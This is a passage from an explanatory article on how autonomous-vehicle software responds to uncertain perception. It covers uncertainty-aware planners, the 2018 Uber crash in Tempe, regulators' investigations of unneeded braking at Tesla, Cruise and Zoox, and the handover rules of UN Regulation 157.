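| Person, then cone | High | Began to steer around him, then returned to the lane centre | Steered around him fully |
| Cone, then person | High | Drove straight past without steering away | Steered around him fully |
| Person | High | Steered around him | Steered around him earlier and more widely |
| Person | Low | Steered around him | Much the same as the baseline |

In the first two cases the new planner did not need the correct label. It left extra room around the sweeper because the label was uncertain, much as the cost example favoured slowing for a patch that was probably a shadow. In the third case the label was correct throughout, so the wider swerve had no benefit, and on a narrow street it could take the car towards oncoming traffic.

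Four cases with one kind of confusion are limited evidence, and Peng and colleagues acknowledged that the full system had not yet encountered such situations on a road. The planner also responded to uncertainty by steering, which requires free space beside the car. For risks too great to steer around, they recommended reduced operation or pulling over, but did not test either. The computing demands were modest for 2022. With the five networks running in parallel on one consumer graphics card, the detector processed about 30 live camera frames a second.

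### A racing car that slows when its classifier is unsure

*Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a car slows down when its classifier is uncertain. The driverless car was built for a student racing competition, where coloured cones mark the track. From a camera image, the classifier assigns the track ahead to one of seven layouts: straight, or an easy, medium or hard turn to the left or right.

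The researchers trained and tuned three networks on 735 images and tested them on 184 others. The random-set network chose the right layout 75.54 per cent of the time, compared with 67.93 per cent for an ordinary network and 56.52 per cent for a Bayesian one. When they merged the turns into plain left and right, the gaps shrank and the scores rose to 87.50, 81.06 and 82.60 per cent respectively. The random-set network's entropy was clearly higher on 268 held-back images of fallen cones, random cones and confusing junctions than on normal track.

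On the car, the entropy scales the speed that the planner requests:

| Entropy of the prediction | Speed allowed |
|---|---|
| Below 2.2 | 100% of the request |
| 2.2 to 2.3 | 90% |
| 2.3 to 2.4 | 80% |
| 2.4 to 2.6 | 60% |
| 2.6 and above | Throttle cut, to a full stop |

These thresholds are high. They make sense only if entropy is measured in bits, which gives a maximum of 2.81 for seven layouts. The car would continue at full speed if the classifier were split evenly between "straight" and "hard left" (1 bit), or even between four layouts (2 bits). When the network confused hard right turns with easy left ones, its average entropy was 2.31, which reduces the speed by only a fifth. A rule based on the consequences of each mistake would slow the car much earlier when the classifier is split evenly between a straight road and a hard bend.

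On a normal lap, the rule did not change the speed for about the first 35 seconds, then reduced it slightly in the turns that followed and brought the car close to a stop at some tight or ambiguous points. On a track with random and fallen cones, it held the speed far below the planner's target for long stretches. The near-stops on the normal lap would be at least a nuisance if there were traffic behind. Manchingal and colleagues show that uncertainty can be used to control a real car's speed, but they give no lap times, computing requirements or counts of driving errors, so it is unclear how many mistakes the slowing prevented.

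### Yielding at a junction

Xu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline*, counted collisions. Their car crosses a junction without traffic lights while another vehicle approaches and may go straight, turn left or turn right. Three filters run side by side, one for each manoeuvre, and the software compares each filter's prediction with the vehicle's measured movement to give the manoeuvre a probability. It then forecasts the path for each manoeuvre, along with a spread that widens with time, and computes the probability of a collision:

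P = 1 − Φ(d/σ)

Here d is the expected gap between the two vehicles at their closest approach, σ is the combined uncertainty about their positions along the line between them, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of 1 metre with a σ of 0.4 metres gives a probability of 0.6 per cent. If σ grows to 0.5 metres and the gap stays the same, the probability rises to 2.3 per cent. The car may use its whole lane when the probability is below 1 per cent, but above that it must stay short of the area that the other vehicle is about to cross.

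In 100 simulated crossings, Xu and colleagues compared this planner with two others. The first treated the other vehicle's future path as known. The second included the 1 per cent limit directly in the optimization that chooses the path.

| Planner | Collisions | Reached the exit | Neither | Travel time compared with an empty junction | Computing time per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path treated as known | 36 | 64 | 0 | 1.23 times | 18.0 ms |
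| Limit inside the optimization | 10 | 58 | 32 | 1.91 times | 22.6 ms |
| Xu and colleagues | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1.91 times | 12.7 ms |

The second planner failed because the clearance it required grew with the uncertainty until it was wider than the lane. In 14.2 per cent of cycles, the optimizer found no permissible path. The car then repeated its last workable command, which led to a crash in some runs and a freeze in others. Xu and colleagues avoid this by working out the safe area first and planning inside it.

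No collisions in 100 runs is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3 per cent. The simulation supplied the other vehicle's position with well-behaved random noise, so it never tested a camera detector missing the vehicle altogether. A detector would also add its own computing time to the 12.7 milliseconds. The same holds for the trials with small robots on a floor three metres square, where a motion-capture system tracked both robots.

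Another weakness is that the decision rule considers only the most likely manoeuvre. Xu and colleagues respond that when two manoeuvres are almost equally likely, the uncertainty about the vehicle's position grows and makes the car more careful. That helps less when one manoeuvre is much more likely than the other. If there is a 10% chance that the vehicle will turn left across the car's path, for example, the rule does not consider that turn.

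### What each signal of doubt can miss

| Signal | When it warns | Computing cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one network | The probabilities spread over several labels | Almost none | Confident mistakes and objects without a box |
| Ensemble | Separately trained networks differ | One run per network | Mistakes that all the networks make |
| Disagreement between sensors | Camera and lidar, for example, report different scenes | A second perception chain | Objects that both miss |
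| Conformal prediction set | The set contains several labels or covers a large area | Little on the road, but it needs calibration data | Changes since calibration |

The five networks in Peng and colleagues' ensemble learned from the same images, so all five may fail to recognize an object absent from those images. If none of them draws a box around it, the entropy formula has no input. The penalty for missing networks helps only if at least one network detects the object.

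Separate sensors are less likely to fail together. Mobileye, a company that makes cameras and software for driver assistance and self-driving, uses one perception channel for cameras and another for lidar and radar. It argues that the probability of missing a critical object is then the product of the two channels' probabilities. If each misses one object in 10,000, both would miss one in 100 million, but only if the misses are independent. If the second channel also misses 1 per cent of the objects the first misses, because of heavy spray for instance, both would miss one in a million, a hundred times as many. Yatbaz and colleagues say that checking for inconsistencies works only if enough of the outputs are correct to expose the wrong ones. A disagreement also does not show which sensor is right.

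Conformal prediction uses past errors to produce sets like the "shadow or obstacle" set in the previous section. Suppose engineers check 1,000 forecasts of pedestrians' positions one second ahead and find that about 950 were within 0.8 metres of the actual position. The car can then draw a circle with a radius of 0.8 metres around each new forecast and expect it to contain the pedestrian about 95 per cent of the time. The method needs no assumption about how the network works. But the 95 per cent is an average. If one pedestrian in ten walks at night, coverage could be 99 per cent by day and only 59 per cent by night.

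All four signals describe perception rather than its consequences. Chen and colleagues point out that even a confident prediction about something close to the car's path can lead to an unsafe decision.

### When the uncertainty estimate is itself wrong

A planner that responds to uncertainty will drive badly if its uncertainty estimate is wrong. Xu and colleagues tested this by corrupting one input at a time. When they replaced the manoeuvre probabilities with a single manoeuvre picked at random and treated as certain, which was wrong two times in three, there were 29 collisions in 100 runs. A forecast that assumed straight-line movement led to 9 collisions. Position data that made the planner underestimate the uncertainty in the vehicles' positions led to 5, because the car drove more aggressively and left too little room to brake.

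Shah and colleagues measured the effect in simulated traffic where the other vehicles react to the car. They gave the same planner forecasts from the two predictors described earlier, only one of which had learned to use the detector's class probabilities. With eight-second forecasts, the car scored 0.79 out of 1 with that predictor and 0.55 with the other, which had poor uncertainty estimates. It scored 0.72 when the forecasts assumed that everyone keeps their current speed. The higher-scoring predictor was less accurate about where vehicles would go in these scenes, but its margins of error were more realistic. The scenes contained no class probabilities, so its advantage came from what it had learned in training, and the test does not show the benefit of passing on the detector's uncertainty during driving.

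A second test multiplied both predictors' variances by a fixed factor before passing them to the planner. A factor of 4 doubles the width of the margin around each vehicle.

| Factor | Score, predictor trained with class probabilities | Time to collision, same predictor | Score, predictor trained without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.76 | 2.27 s | 0.58 |
| 1/3 | 0.77 | 2.35 s | 0.58 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.73 | 3.19 s | 0.56 |
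| 2 | 0.71 | 1.83 s | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 2.04 s | 0.47 |

For the better predictor, smaller margins let the car make more progress but cut the time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit something at its current speed. Larger margins lowered the score without lengthening that time, so overstating the uncertainty brought no visible safety benefit. The differences between neighbouring rows are within the statistical noise. No factor made the other predictor work well. In one scene it failed to predict that a vehicle behind might turn right, and a wider margin in the wrong place does little to protect against that turn.

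Conformal sets have a similar weakness, because their guarantee holds only while the car drives in the conditions that supplied the calibration data (Rahaman and Deshmukh, 2026, *When Environments Shift*). Traffic density, visibility and local habits all change. The car can also cause such a change itself. Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, notes that when a car becomes more careful, the drivers around it respond and no longer behave as they did in the data. For example, they may cut into the longer gap that a cautious car leaves. Binny proposes recalibrating repeatedly as the behaviour of the car and the other drivers settles.

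Underestimating uncertainty is the more dangerous error, because nothing then prompts the car to slow down. This also happened when glare and fog blinded the cameras of Tesla's Full Self-Driving. Xu and colleagues saw the opposite in one robot run, when the other robot zigzagged in a way that matched none of the three manoeuvres. The probabilities swung back and forth, and the planner stayed cautious until the way was clear.

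### Hidden road users and the limit to caution

A car's sensors cannot detect a child hidden behind a parked van, and the child does not raise the entropy of the car's predictions or make its sensors disagree. To pass the van safely, the car has to allow for the possibility that someone is there. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from Mobileye, proposes a way to do this called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS translates the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas for five rules. A car must not hit the vehicle in front, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must take care where visibility is poor, and it must avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another.

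The first rule shows how RSS works. The minimum distance to the vehicle in front is

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + ρa)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B)

where v₁ is the speed of the car behind and v₂ that of the car in front. During its response time ρ, the rear car may still accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than B. If both cars travel at 14 metres a second, with a response time of half a second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the distance is about 23 metres. If the rear car allowed for a front car that could stop instantly, the distance would be about 35 metres. The choice of B therefore decides how much bad luck the car must prepare for, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such values.

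They treat hidden road users the same way. The car must assume that any hidden spot may contain someone moving at any speed, unless that would be unreasonable. One unreasonable case is a hidden person or vehicle moving faster than a set limit, which can depend on the road and on who has priority. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much this limit matters. Suppose a pedestrian could emerge two metres from the car's path, and the car takes half a second to respond, brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and must stop before she reaches its path.

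| Assumed top speed of the hidden person | Time to reach the car's path | Highest safe speed for the car |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s (slow walk) | 2.0 s | 43 km/h |
| 2 m/s (jog) | 1.0 s | 14 km/h |
| 3 m/s (run) | 0.67 s | 5 km/h |
| 7 m/s (electric bike) | 0.29 s | None |

If Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is set to assume that pedestrians move no faster than a slow walk, and a child runs out, the car may hit the child without having broken the rules. The car would not be responsible under RSS, which assigns responsibility for crashes and prevents all of them only if everyone follows its rules.

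The second kind of unreasonable situation can arise only through improper driving. At 30 metres a second, a car braking at 10 metres per second squared needs 45 metres to stop. A driver who feared a stationary vehicle hidden by the car in front would have to keep at least that distance, and motorway drivers often keep less. Under RSS, the car may assume that the driver in front is also keeping a safe distance. If that driver swerves around a stationary vehicle at the last moment, the car behind may hit it, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that nobody may be clearly responsible.

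Mobileye defends these assumptions by describing a residential road with parked vehicles on both sides. The safest car would crawl along in case a child on a fast electric bike shot out. Mobileye says that no human drives like that and that it would block traffic. The company argues that society accepts some "reasonable risk" and that regulation should define how much. Mobileye would benefit commercially from rules that allow normal speeds, but driving slowly does cause delays. Slowing from 40 to 15 km/h for 300 metres increases the travel time from 27 to 72 seconds. In Xu and colleagues' simulation, the cautious planner took 1.47 times as long to cross a junction with a right-turning vehicle as to cross an empty one. The planner that treated paths as known took 1.18 times as long, and none of the three planners crashed in these crossings. With three other vehicles at the junction, the cautious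 planner's average rose to 2.88 times the empty-junction time.

Mobileye applies this argument only to decisions about what others might do. It sees no such trade-off in perception, because a car is either there or not, and fewer errors make a vehicle both safer and better. A better detector does improve both, but any given detector still has a threshold that trades missed detections against false alarms. Deciding how much to slow for a doubtful patch is therefore also a question of reasonable risk, just like deciding how much to slow for a parked van.

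## Missed obstacles and false alarms: the 2018 Uber crash and unneeded braking

The planners in the previous section leave more room or slow down when a label is doubtful. The software in the cars Uber was testing on public roads in Arizona in 2018 did nearly the opposite. If it could not tell what an object was, it assumed the object was standing still. When a crash could be prevented only by hard braking, it waited one second before braking in case the alarm was false. On 18 March 2018, one of these cars struck and killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe.

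The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's sensor recordings to reconstruct the crash to within tenths of a second. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car, a modified Volvo XC90, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes when it approached the spot at roughly 45 mph (72 km/h), the speed limit. It was 9:58 p.m., and street lights lit the road. The woman, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle from left to right across the car's side of the road, where there was no crosswalk.

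An Uber employee sat behind the wheel as the safety driver. Uber wanted the system to do all the driving on mapped routes, but during the tests it depended on her much as a Level 2 system depends on its driver.

### The last six seconds

The car had one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and the system reported no fault in any of them. Radar first detected the woman when she was about 107 metres away.

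| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Class given to the woman | Forecast of her path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 71.8 | Unknown | Standing still, outside the car's path | None |
| 4.2 | 72.1 | Vehicle | Standing still, outside the car's path | None |
| 3.9 | 72.1 | Vehicle | Driving along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 71.9 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown | Switches between standing still and driving along the left lane | None |
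| 2.6 | 71.8 | Bicycle | Standing still, outside the car's path | None |
| 2.5 | 71.8 | Bicycle | Riding along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 70.5 | Unknown | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her on the right |
| 1.2 | 69.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 65.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Suppression ends, an alert sounds and the car plans a gradual slowdown |
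| 0.02 | 62.8 | – | – | The safety driver turns the wheel |

The car slowed slightly before the final alert because its route included a right turn at the next junction, not in response to the woman.

### How each new label erased her movement

Uber's software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other" (unknown). It forecast the object's path from its tracking history (where it had been) and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the tracking history and started again as if the object had just appeared.

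A person walking at 1.5 metres a second moves 75 centimetres in half a second. A tracker that keeps the positions at the start and end of that half second can work out that the person's path crosses the car's lane. In the 4.4 seconds between the first detection and the emergency, a person at that pace walks 6.6 metres. Uber's software repeatedly had only one position for the woman, so it kept forecasting that she would stay where she was.

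Keeping the same label for a few tenths of a second did not help much, because the software inferred the wrong goal from it. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the software had classified the pedestrian as a vehicle long enough to have a short history, but it expected a vehicle in the left lane to drive along that lane. It made the same forecast at 2.5 seconds, when it classified her as a bicycle, although she had been walking across the road for at least three seconds by then.

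The software assigned no goal to unknown objects. It treated them as stationary and counted them as possible obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path. As a result, 1.5 seconds before impact, when the woman was partly in the car's lane, it planned to pass her on the right, the direction she was walking. The plan could work only if she stood still, and 0.3 seconds later it was impossible.

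Classifying the pedestrian correctly would have only partly solved the problem. The software did not assign a goal of crossing to pedestrians outside a crosswalk, though it could predict a crossing from their measured movement if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. The NTSB concluded that Uber should have managed this risk better. The company's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its safety drivers had encountered people crossing between junctions, and it trained those drivers to expect them.

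For more than four seconds before the car recognised an emergency, there were signs that its perception was uncertain. Peng and colleagues' planner, which keeps well clear of anything whose label is uncertain, would have had a reason to react, whereas Uber's software treated each new label as correct. When the label began to switch back and forth, 3.8 seconds before impact, the car was about 72 metres away and could have stopped short of the woman by braking at just under 3 metres per second squared, which is firm but ordinary. This is easy to say in hindsight, but she was still outside the car's lane, and a car that braked like that for every unclear object in the next lane would be a nuisance and sometimes a danger to the traffic behind it.

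### One second without brakes

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which the car could avoid a collision only by braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or by changing its braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed, a rate engineers call jerk. When the software detected an emergency, it began a one-second period that Uber called action suppression, during which the car did not brake for the hazard. In that second the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The safety driver could also take over, but the car did not alert her that the period had begun.

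If braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision, the car then braked as hard as they allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

Uber told the NTSB that it had added the suppression because false alarms could trigger unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The concern was plausible. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test vehicles had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the Uber car. Some of those drivers may have been inattentive, but a car that brakes without a visible reason makes such crashes more likely.

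In Tempe, the one-second delay in braking began when the car was about 22 metres from the woman, and the car covered about 19 of those metres before the delay ended. Immediate braking within Uber's limits would probably not have prevented the collision. Going by the recorded speeds, it would have reduced the impact speed from 63 km/h to only about 50 km/h, because the limit on jerk made the braking force build up slowly. With the limit that Uber adopted after the crash, 20 metres per second cubed, the impact speed would have been roughly 35 km/h. A slower car would also have given her a little more time to get out of its path.

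The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression may be technically reasonable, since developers expect false alarms in an unfinished system. It objected to combining the suppression with a rule against braking to soften a crash, and found that this rule increased the risk of testing on public roads.

Suppressing the doubtful detection was a decision to keep driving for that second unless a person intervened. This was much like the rule of waiting and then keeping to the route, which missed the most hazards in Abasıkeleş-Turgut's simulation.

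### The safety driver and the disabled Volvo brakes

The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its log recorded no such activity.

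According to the NTSB, an attentive safety driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, with the pedestrian in plain view ahead. Full braking at any time in the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car before it reached her.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It listed contributing factors including Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of safety drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that seldom fails. The driver had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. Uber had put two employees in each car until about five months before the crash, when it gave both jobs to one person.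 It had cameras pointing at its safety drivers but rarely looked at the recordings. The NTSB also cited the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

The Volvo came from the factory with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians. The NTSB found that Uber switched them off whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the Volvo's brake module had no way to prioritize between two competing commands.

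Volvo simulated how its equipment would have responded, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before the impact and the brakes would have engaged at 1.4 seconds. The car missed her in 17 variations, because slowing it gave her time to clear its path, and hit her at under 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. These are best-case figures, since Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the top speed at which its pedestrian braking was designed to work. But when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, staged the crash on a closed course with a dummy, an ordinary XC90 also either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before reaching it. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without replacing all its functions.

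### What Uber changed

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h) and with two employees in the car. Its software now kept an object's history when it reclassified the object, and treated crossing between junctions as a possible goal for a pedestrian. Uber removed the suppression, allowed emergency braking to soften a crash as well as prevent one, and left Volvo's systems on. It also moved its own radars to another frequency.

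When Uber replayed the crash in simulation, the new software classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, forecast that she would cross, and braked in time. Uber ran this test itself, on a crash its engineers knew in detail. The company also reported that false alarms had not increased since it removed the suppression, but it was driving at 25 mph on a single loop. A car at 25 mph needs less than a third of the stopping distance of a car at 45 mph, so it can wait for a clearer view before it has to brake hard.

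### Braking when nothing is there

Braking for a doubtful detection also carries risk, much of it for the people behind the car. Suppose a motorcycle is following a robotaxi, both at 50 km/h. The robotaxi brakes at 7 metres per second squared for something that is not there, and the rider takes one second to react and then brakes equally hard. The rider needs a gap of about 14 metres to avoid a collision. If the robotaxi slows at 2 metres per second squared instead, and the rider reacts just as late, a gap of a few metres is enough.

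The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has investigated this kind of braking at Tesla, Amazon's Zoox and Cruise, which was General Motors' robotaxi company. All three investigations are closed.

| | Tesla | Cruise | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Automated driving system | Automated driving system |
| Investigation | February 2022 to June 2026 | December 2022 to August 2024 | May 2024 to March 2025 |
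| Vehicles | 695,000 | 1,194 | 258 |
| What NHTSA counted | 25,900 incident reports | 7,632 hard-braking events | 4 collisions |
| Crashes | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Crashes with injuries | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Outcome | Closed without a recall | Recall and new software | Recall and new software |

The incident counts for Tesla and Cruise are not comparable. Tesla's are mostly reports from drivers who thought the braking was wrong. Cruise's come from the cars' own records and include every stop above a set severity, so they may include many justified stops.

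### Tesla: many reports, no crashes

The Tesla investigation concerned what drivers call phantom braking. NHTSA opened the case with *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), estimating that it involved 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. The figure had risen to 695,000 when the agency closed the case with *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). Drivers typically reported that the car had lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at motorway speed, with no vehicle ahead in the lane. Those ranges cover everything from gentle slowing to emergency braking. Many drivers described sunny weather and shadows on the road.

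The shadows are consistent with the dark patch in Manchingal and colleagues' example, but drivers' reports cannot establish what the software responded to. Sunny days have more shadows but probably also more cars on the road. NHTSA found that some of the pattern in Tesla's data matched the company's switch in mid-2021 from combining radar with cameras to using cameras alone. This would be expected if radar had been helping to rule out false obstacles, though it is weak evidence by itself.

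Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022. NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. It closed the case because the cars had stayed in their lanes, had not slowed enough to cause a collision and appeared to pose little danger to drivers, but it said the closure was not a finding that no defect exists. Drivers could also cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator, which a robotaxi passenger can't do.

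The decline is hard to interpret. NHTSA noted that complaints had risen and fallen with publicity, so some of the decline may reflect fading attention. More importantly, phantom-braking complaints would fall whether Tesla had made its software better at telling shadows from objects or had merely raised the threshold at which the car brakes, which would lead to more missed detections.

Later reports concern cars that stopped completely. In October 2025 a lorry hit a Tesla Model 3 that was standing in a live lane of a Florida motorway at night, killing the Tesla's driver. According to Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway*, Tesla's crash data show that driver assistance was engaged. Nobody has publicly established why the car stopped, though a false detection and an incapacitated driver are both possible explanations. NHTSA's investigation did not cover the car because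 it was a 2020 model. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* also concerns cars that had stopped on freeways.

### Cruise and Zoox: a few crashes, two recalls

NHTSA began the Cruise investigation after three collisions in which a Cruise car braked hard as another road user came up quickly from behind. A safety driver was on board each time. According to NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024), Cruise's cars contributed to ten crashes, and the four that caused injuries involved vulnerable road users, a group that includes cyclists and motorcyclists.

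Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) gives three possible causes of unneeded braking. The software could wrongly predict what a close follower was about to do, the sensors could lose precision when the follower was very near, or the software could respond mistakenly to a supposed hazard ahead. Only the last is phantom braking in the usual sense. The first two are stranger, because braking is usually the wrong response to a close follower. Braking would make sense if, for example, the software predicted that a motorcyclist behind would pull out and cut in front of the car. If the motorcyclist stayed behind, the braking would cause a collision instead of preventing one.

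Cruise disputed the need for a recall but filed one to settle the investigation. It had shown NHTSA data in which its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers, and its software updates had already reduced the problem. It counted eight possibly related collisions rather than ten. Its comparison with human drivers may be correct, but it doesn't address NHTSA's concern about the crashes that the braking had contributed to.

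The Zoox case began in a similar way, with NHTSA opening it after two rear-end collisions injured motorcyclists (Claims Journal, 2025). NHTSA eventually attributed four collisions partly to the cars' braking, all involving vulnerable road users. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025) lists two situations that could trigger it: a motorcyclist approaching fast from behind, and a cyclist entering a nearby crosswalk. Zoox conceded in its recall filing that its software "may have reacted over-cautiously" (quoted in NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles*, 2025). The company had updated every affected car by 7 November 2024, four months before it filed the recall.

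A cyclist near a crosswalk is a real hazard, so Zoox's cars were right to slow down, but they braked harder than the chance of a collision justified. Braking that hard to protect the cyclist put whoever was riding behind at risk, so caution is not always the safe default.

NHTSA's decisions follow the harm to people more closely than the number of errors. Tesla's 25,900 reports without a crash led to no recall, while four collisions led to one at Zoox. This is a sensible way to rank dangers, but harm depends on luck as well as design, because the same needless stop is harmless on an empty road and can injure a motorcyclist following closely.

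### The crash in Toney, Alabama

A false alarm can also affect the steering. On 26 February 2025 a Tesla Model 3 left a straight two-lane road in Toney, Alabama, hit a tree and rolled over. Its owner, whom reports name only as Wally, says that Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's Level 2 driver-assistance system, was in control. Carscoops (2025) reports that footage from the car's cameras shows it driving normally for 31 seconds. Then, as an oncoming vehicle passes, the car turns hard left, crosses the other lane and leaves the road, hitting the tree less than three seconds after the turn begins. The owner estimated his speed at about 55 mph (89 km/h) and needed seven stitches in his chin.

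Long tree shadows lay across the road, and Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving veers off road, flips car in scary crash* speculated that the software may have mistaken them for an obstacle. Several details cast doubt on this. Futurism noted that the car drove over several shadows, which leaves open why it would have reacted differently to this one. According to Carscoops, the system nearly always slows or stops in tests with objects on the road, and very rarely steers hard. The drivers who complained to NHTSA about shadows also described braking, and their cars stayed in their lanes. Other possible causes are the passing vehicle, a steering fault and an unintended pull on the wheel.

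Even the software version is uncertain. The owner said it was 13.2.8, but Carscoops reported that this version was released on 11 May, more than two months after the crash.

The case also tests the assumption that a Level 2 driver can catch the system's mistakes. The owner says he was watching the road and had no time to react. Electrek estimated that he had less than a second, and pointed out that a late correction might have sent the car into the tree head-on. The safety driver in Tempe had a hazard visible ahead for several seconds, whereas a driver whose software swerves on an empty road has no hazard to see until the wheel moves.

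The NTSB could report how Uber's software classified the woman at each moment because Uber handed over the recordings. The published accounts of the Toney crash are based on video and what the owner said. He had asked Tesla for the car's data, which could show whether the system was engaged when the wheel began to turn, and whether a software command or a force on the steering wheel started the turn.

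## Handing control back to a driver: UN Regulation 157

The owner of the Tesla in Toney had less than a second to correct a system he was supposed to be supervising. A Level 3 system lets the person in the driver's seat read or watch a film, so it has to give much more notice before handing back control. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains the UN's first rules for such a system.

The regulation covers automated lane keeping, which steers, accelerates and brakes for long periods without help from the driver. A driver can switch it on only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, which in practice means motorways. The original text capped the speed at 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 allow up to 130 km/h, but any car that goes above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes by itself during an emergency stop.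 GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a page that tracks the amendments, lists 59 countries and other parties that applied the regulation in 2025. Its summaries of the next four supplements cover topics such as electromagnetic interference and lane changes, and mention no change to the timing or braking limits described here.

### What triggers a request

Carmakers must declare the situations in which their system will issue a transition demand, and the regulation sets a minimum list.

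Some of these situations are known in advance, such as the exit where the driver wants to leave the motorway. For these, the system must request a handover early enough that the car can stop before it gets there if nobody responds. Others are unplanned, and the regulation gives the examples of roadworks, bad weather, an approaching emergency vehicle, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry. For these, the system must request a handover as soon as it detects the problem. It must also do so immediately after any failure that affects its ability to meet the rules, such as the loss of a sensor.

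The driver can also trigger a transition demand by leaving the seat for more than a second, unbuckling the seat belt or pressing a pedal hard enough. The system also monitors whether the driver is fit to take over, which requires at least two separate signs from the last 30 seconds, such as blinking and a deliberate head movement. If it doesn't detect them, it sounds a warning, and if the driver does not react within 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand.

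A driver who falls asleep just after giving those signs could therefore sleep for 45 seconds before the demand begins, and for another 10 before the car starts to stop. At 130 km/h, the car covers about two kilometres in that time. This is acceptable only because the system is still doing all the driving. A Level 2 car would cover the same distance with nobody watching the road.

### Ten seconds, then a stop

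A transition demand starts with a visual signal plus a sound, a vibration or both. The car's own screens stop showing anything unrelated to driving, such as films, and a picture of hands on a steering wheel shows the driver what to do. The distances in this table are for a car that stays at 130 km/h until it starts to brake and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared.

| Time since the demand began | What happens if the person does not respond | Distance travelled |
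|---|---|---|
| 0 s | First signals, screens switch off | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | Stronger warning, including a vibration | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Car begins to stop, hazard lights come on | 361 m |
| 13 s at the earliest, in most cases | Car may start to change lanes to reach a better place to stop | 451 m |
| 19 s | Car is stationary | 524 m |

The ten seconds are a minimum wait before the minimal risk manoeuvre (the regulation writes "minimum risk manoeuvre"), and the clause sets no maximum. But after a severe failure, such as a sudden loss of tyre pressure, the car may begin the manoeuvre at once.

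While it waits for the driver to take over, the system must keep driving. It may slow down, but it may stop only if the situation requires it, for example because something blocks the lane. It must still brake for whatever is in front of it, unlike Uber's software, which suppressed its brakes for one second.

Slowing early shortens the distance the car covers before it stops. If the car slows from 130 to 80 km/h at 2 metres per second squared and holds that speed until the ten seconds are up, it travels about 270 metres in that time instead of 361. It then needs 62 metres to stop instead of 163, which reduces the total from 524 metres to about 330.

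During a minimal-risk stop, the car should aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, though it may briefly brake harder to rouse the driver. It must head for whichever stopping place reduces risk most, such as the hard shoulder, and otherwise stop in its lane. It then keeps its hazard lights on and stays where it is until the driver drives it away. The system remains unavailable until the next engine start.

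The person can end the sequence at any point by taking the wheel, provided the system confirms that they are attentive. One sign of attention is enough, such as looking mainly at the road ahead or at the mirrors. The car may not switch from Level 3 to a function that keeps steering or controlling speed, because the person might not realize which one was on. Emergency braking and stability control stay active.

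### Why a handover cannot settle a doubt about an object

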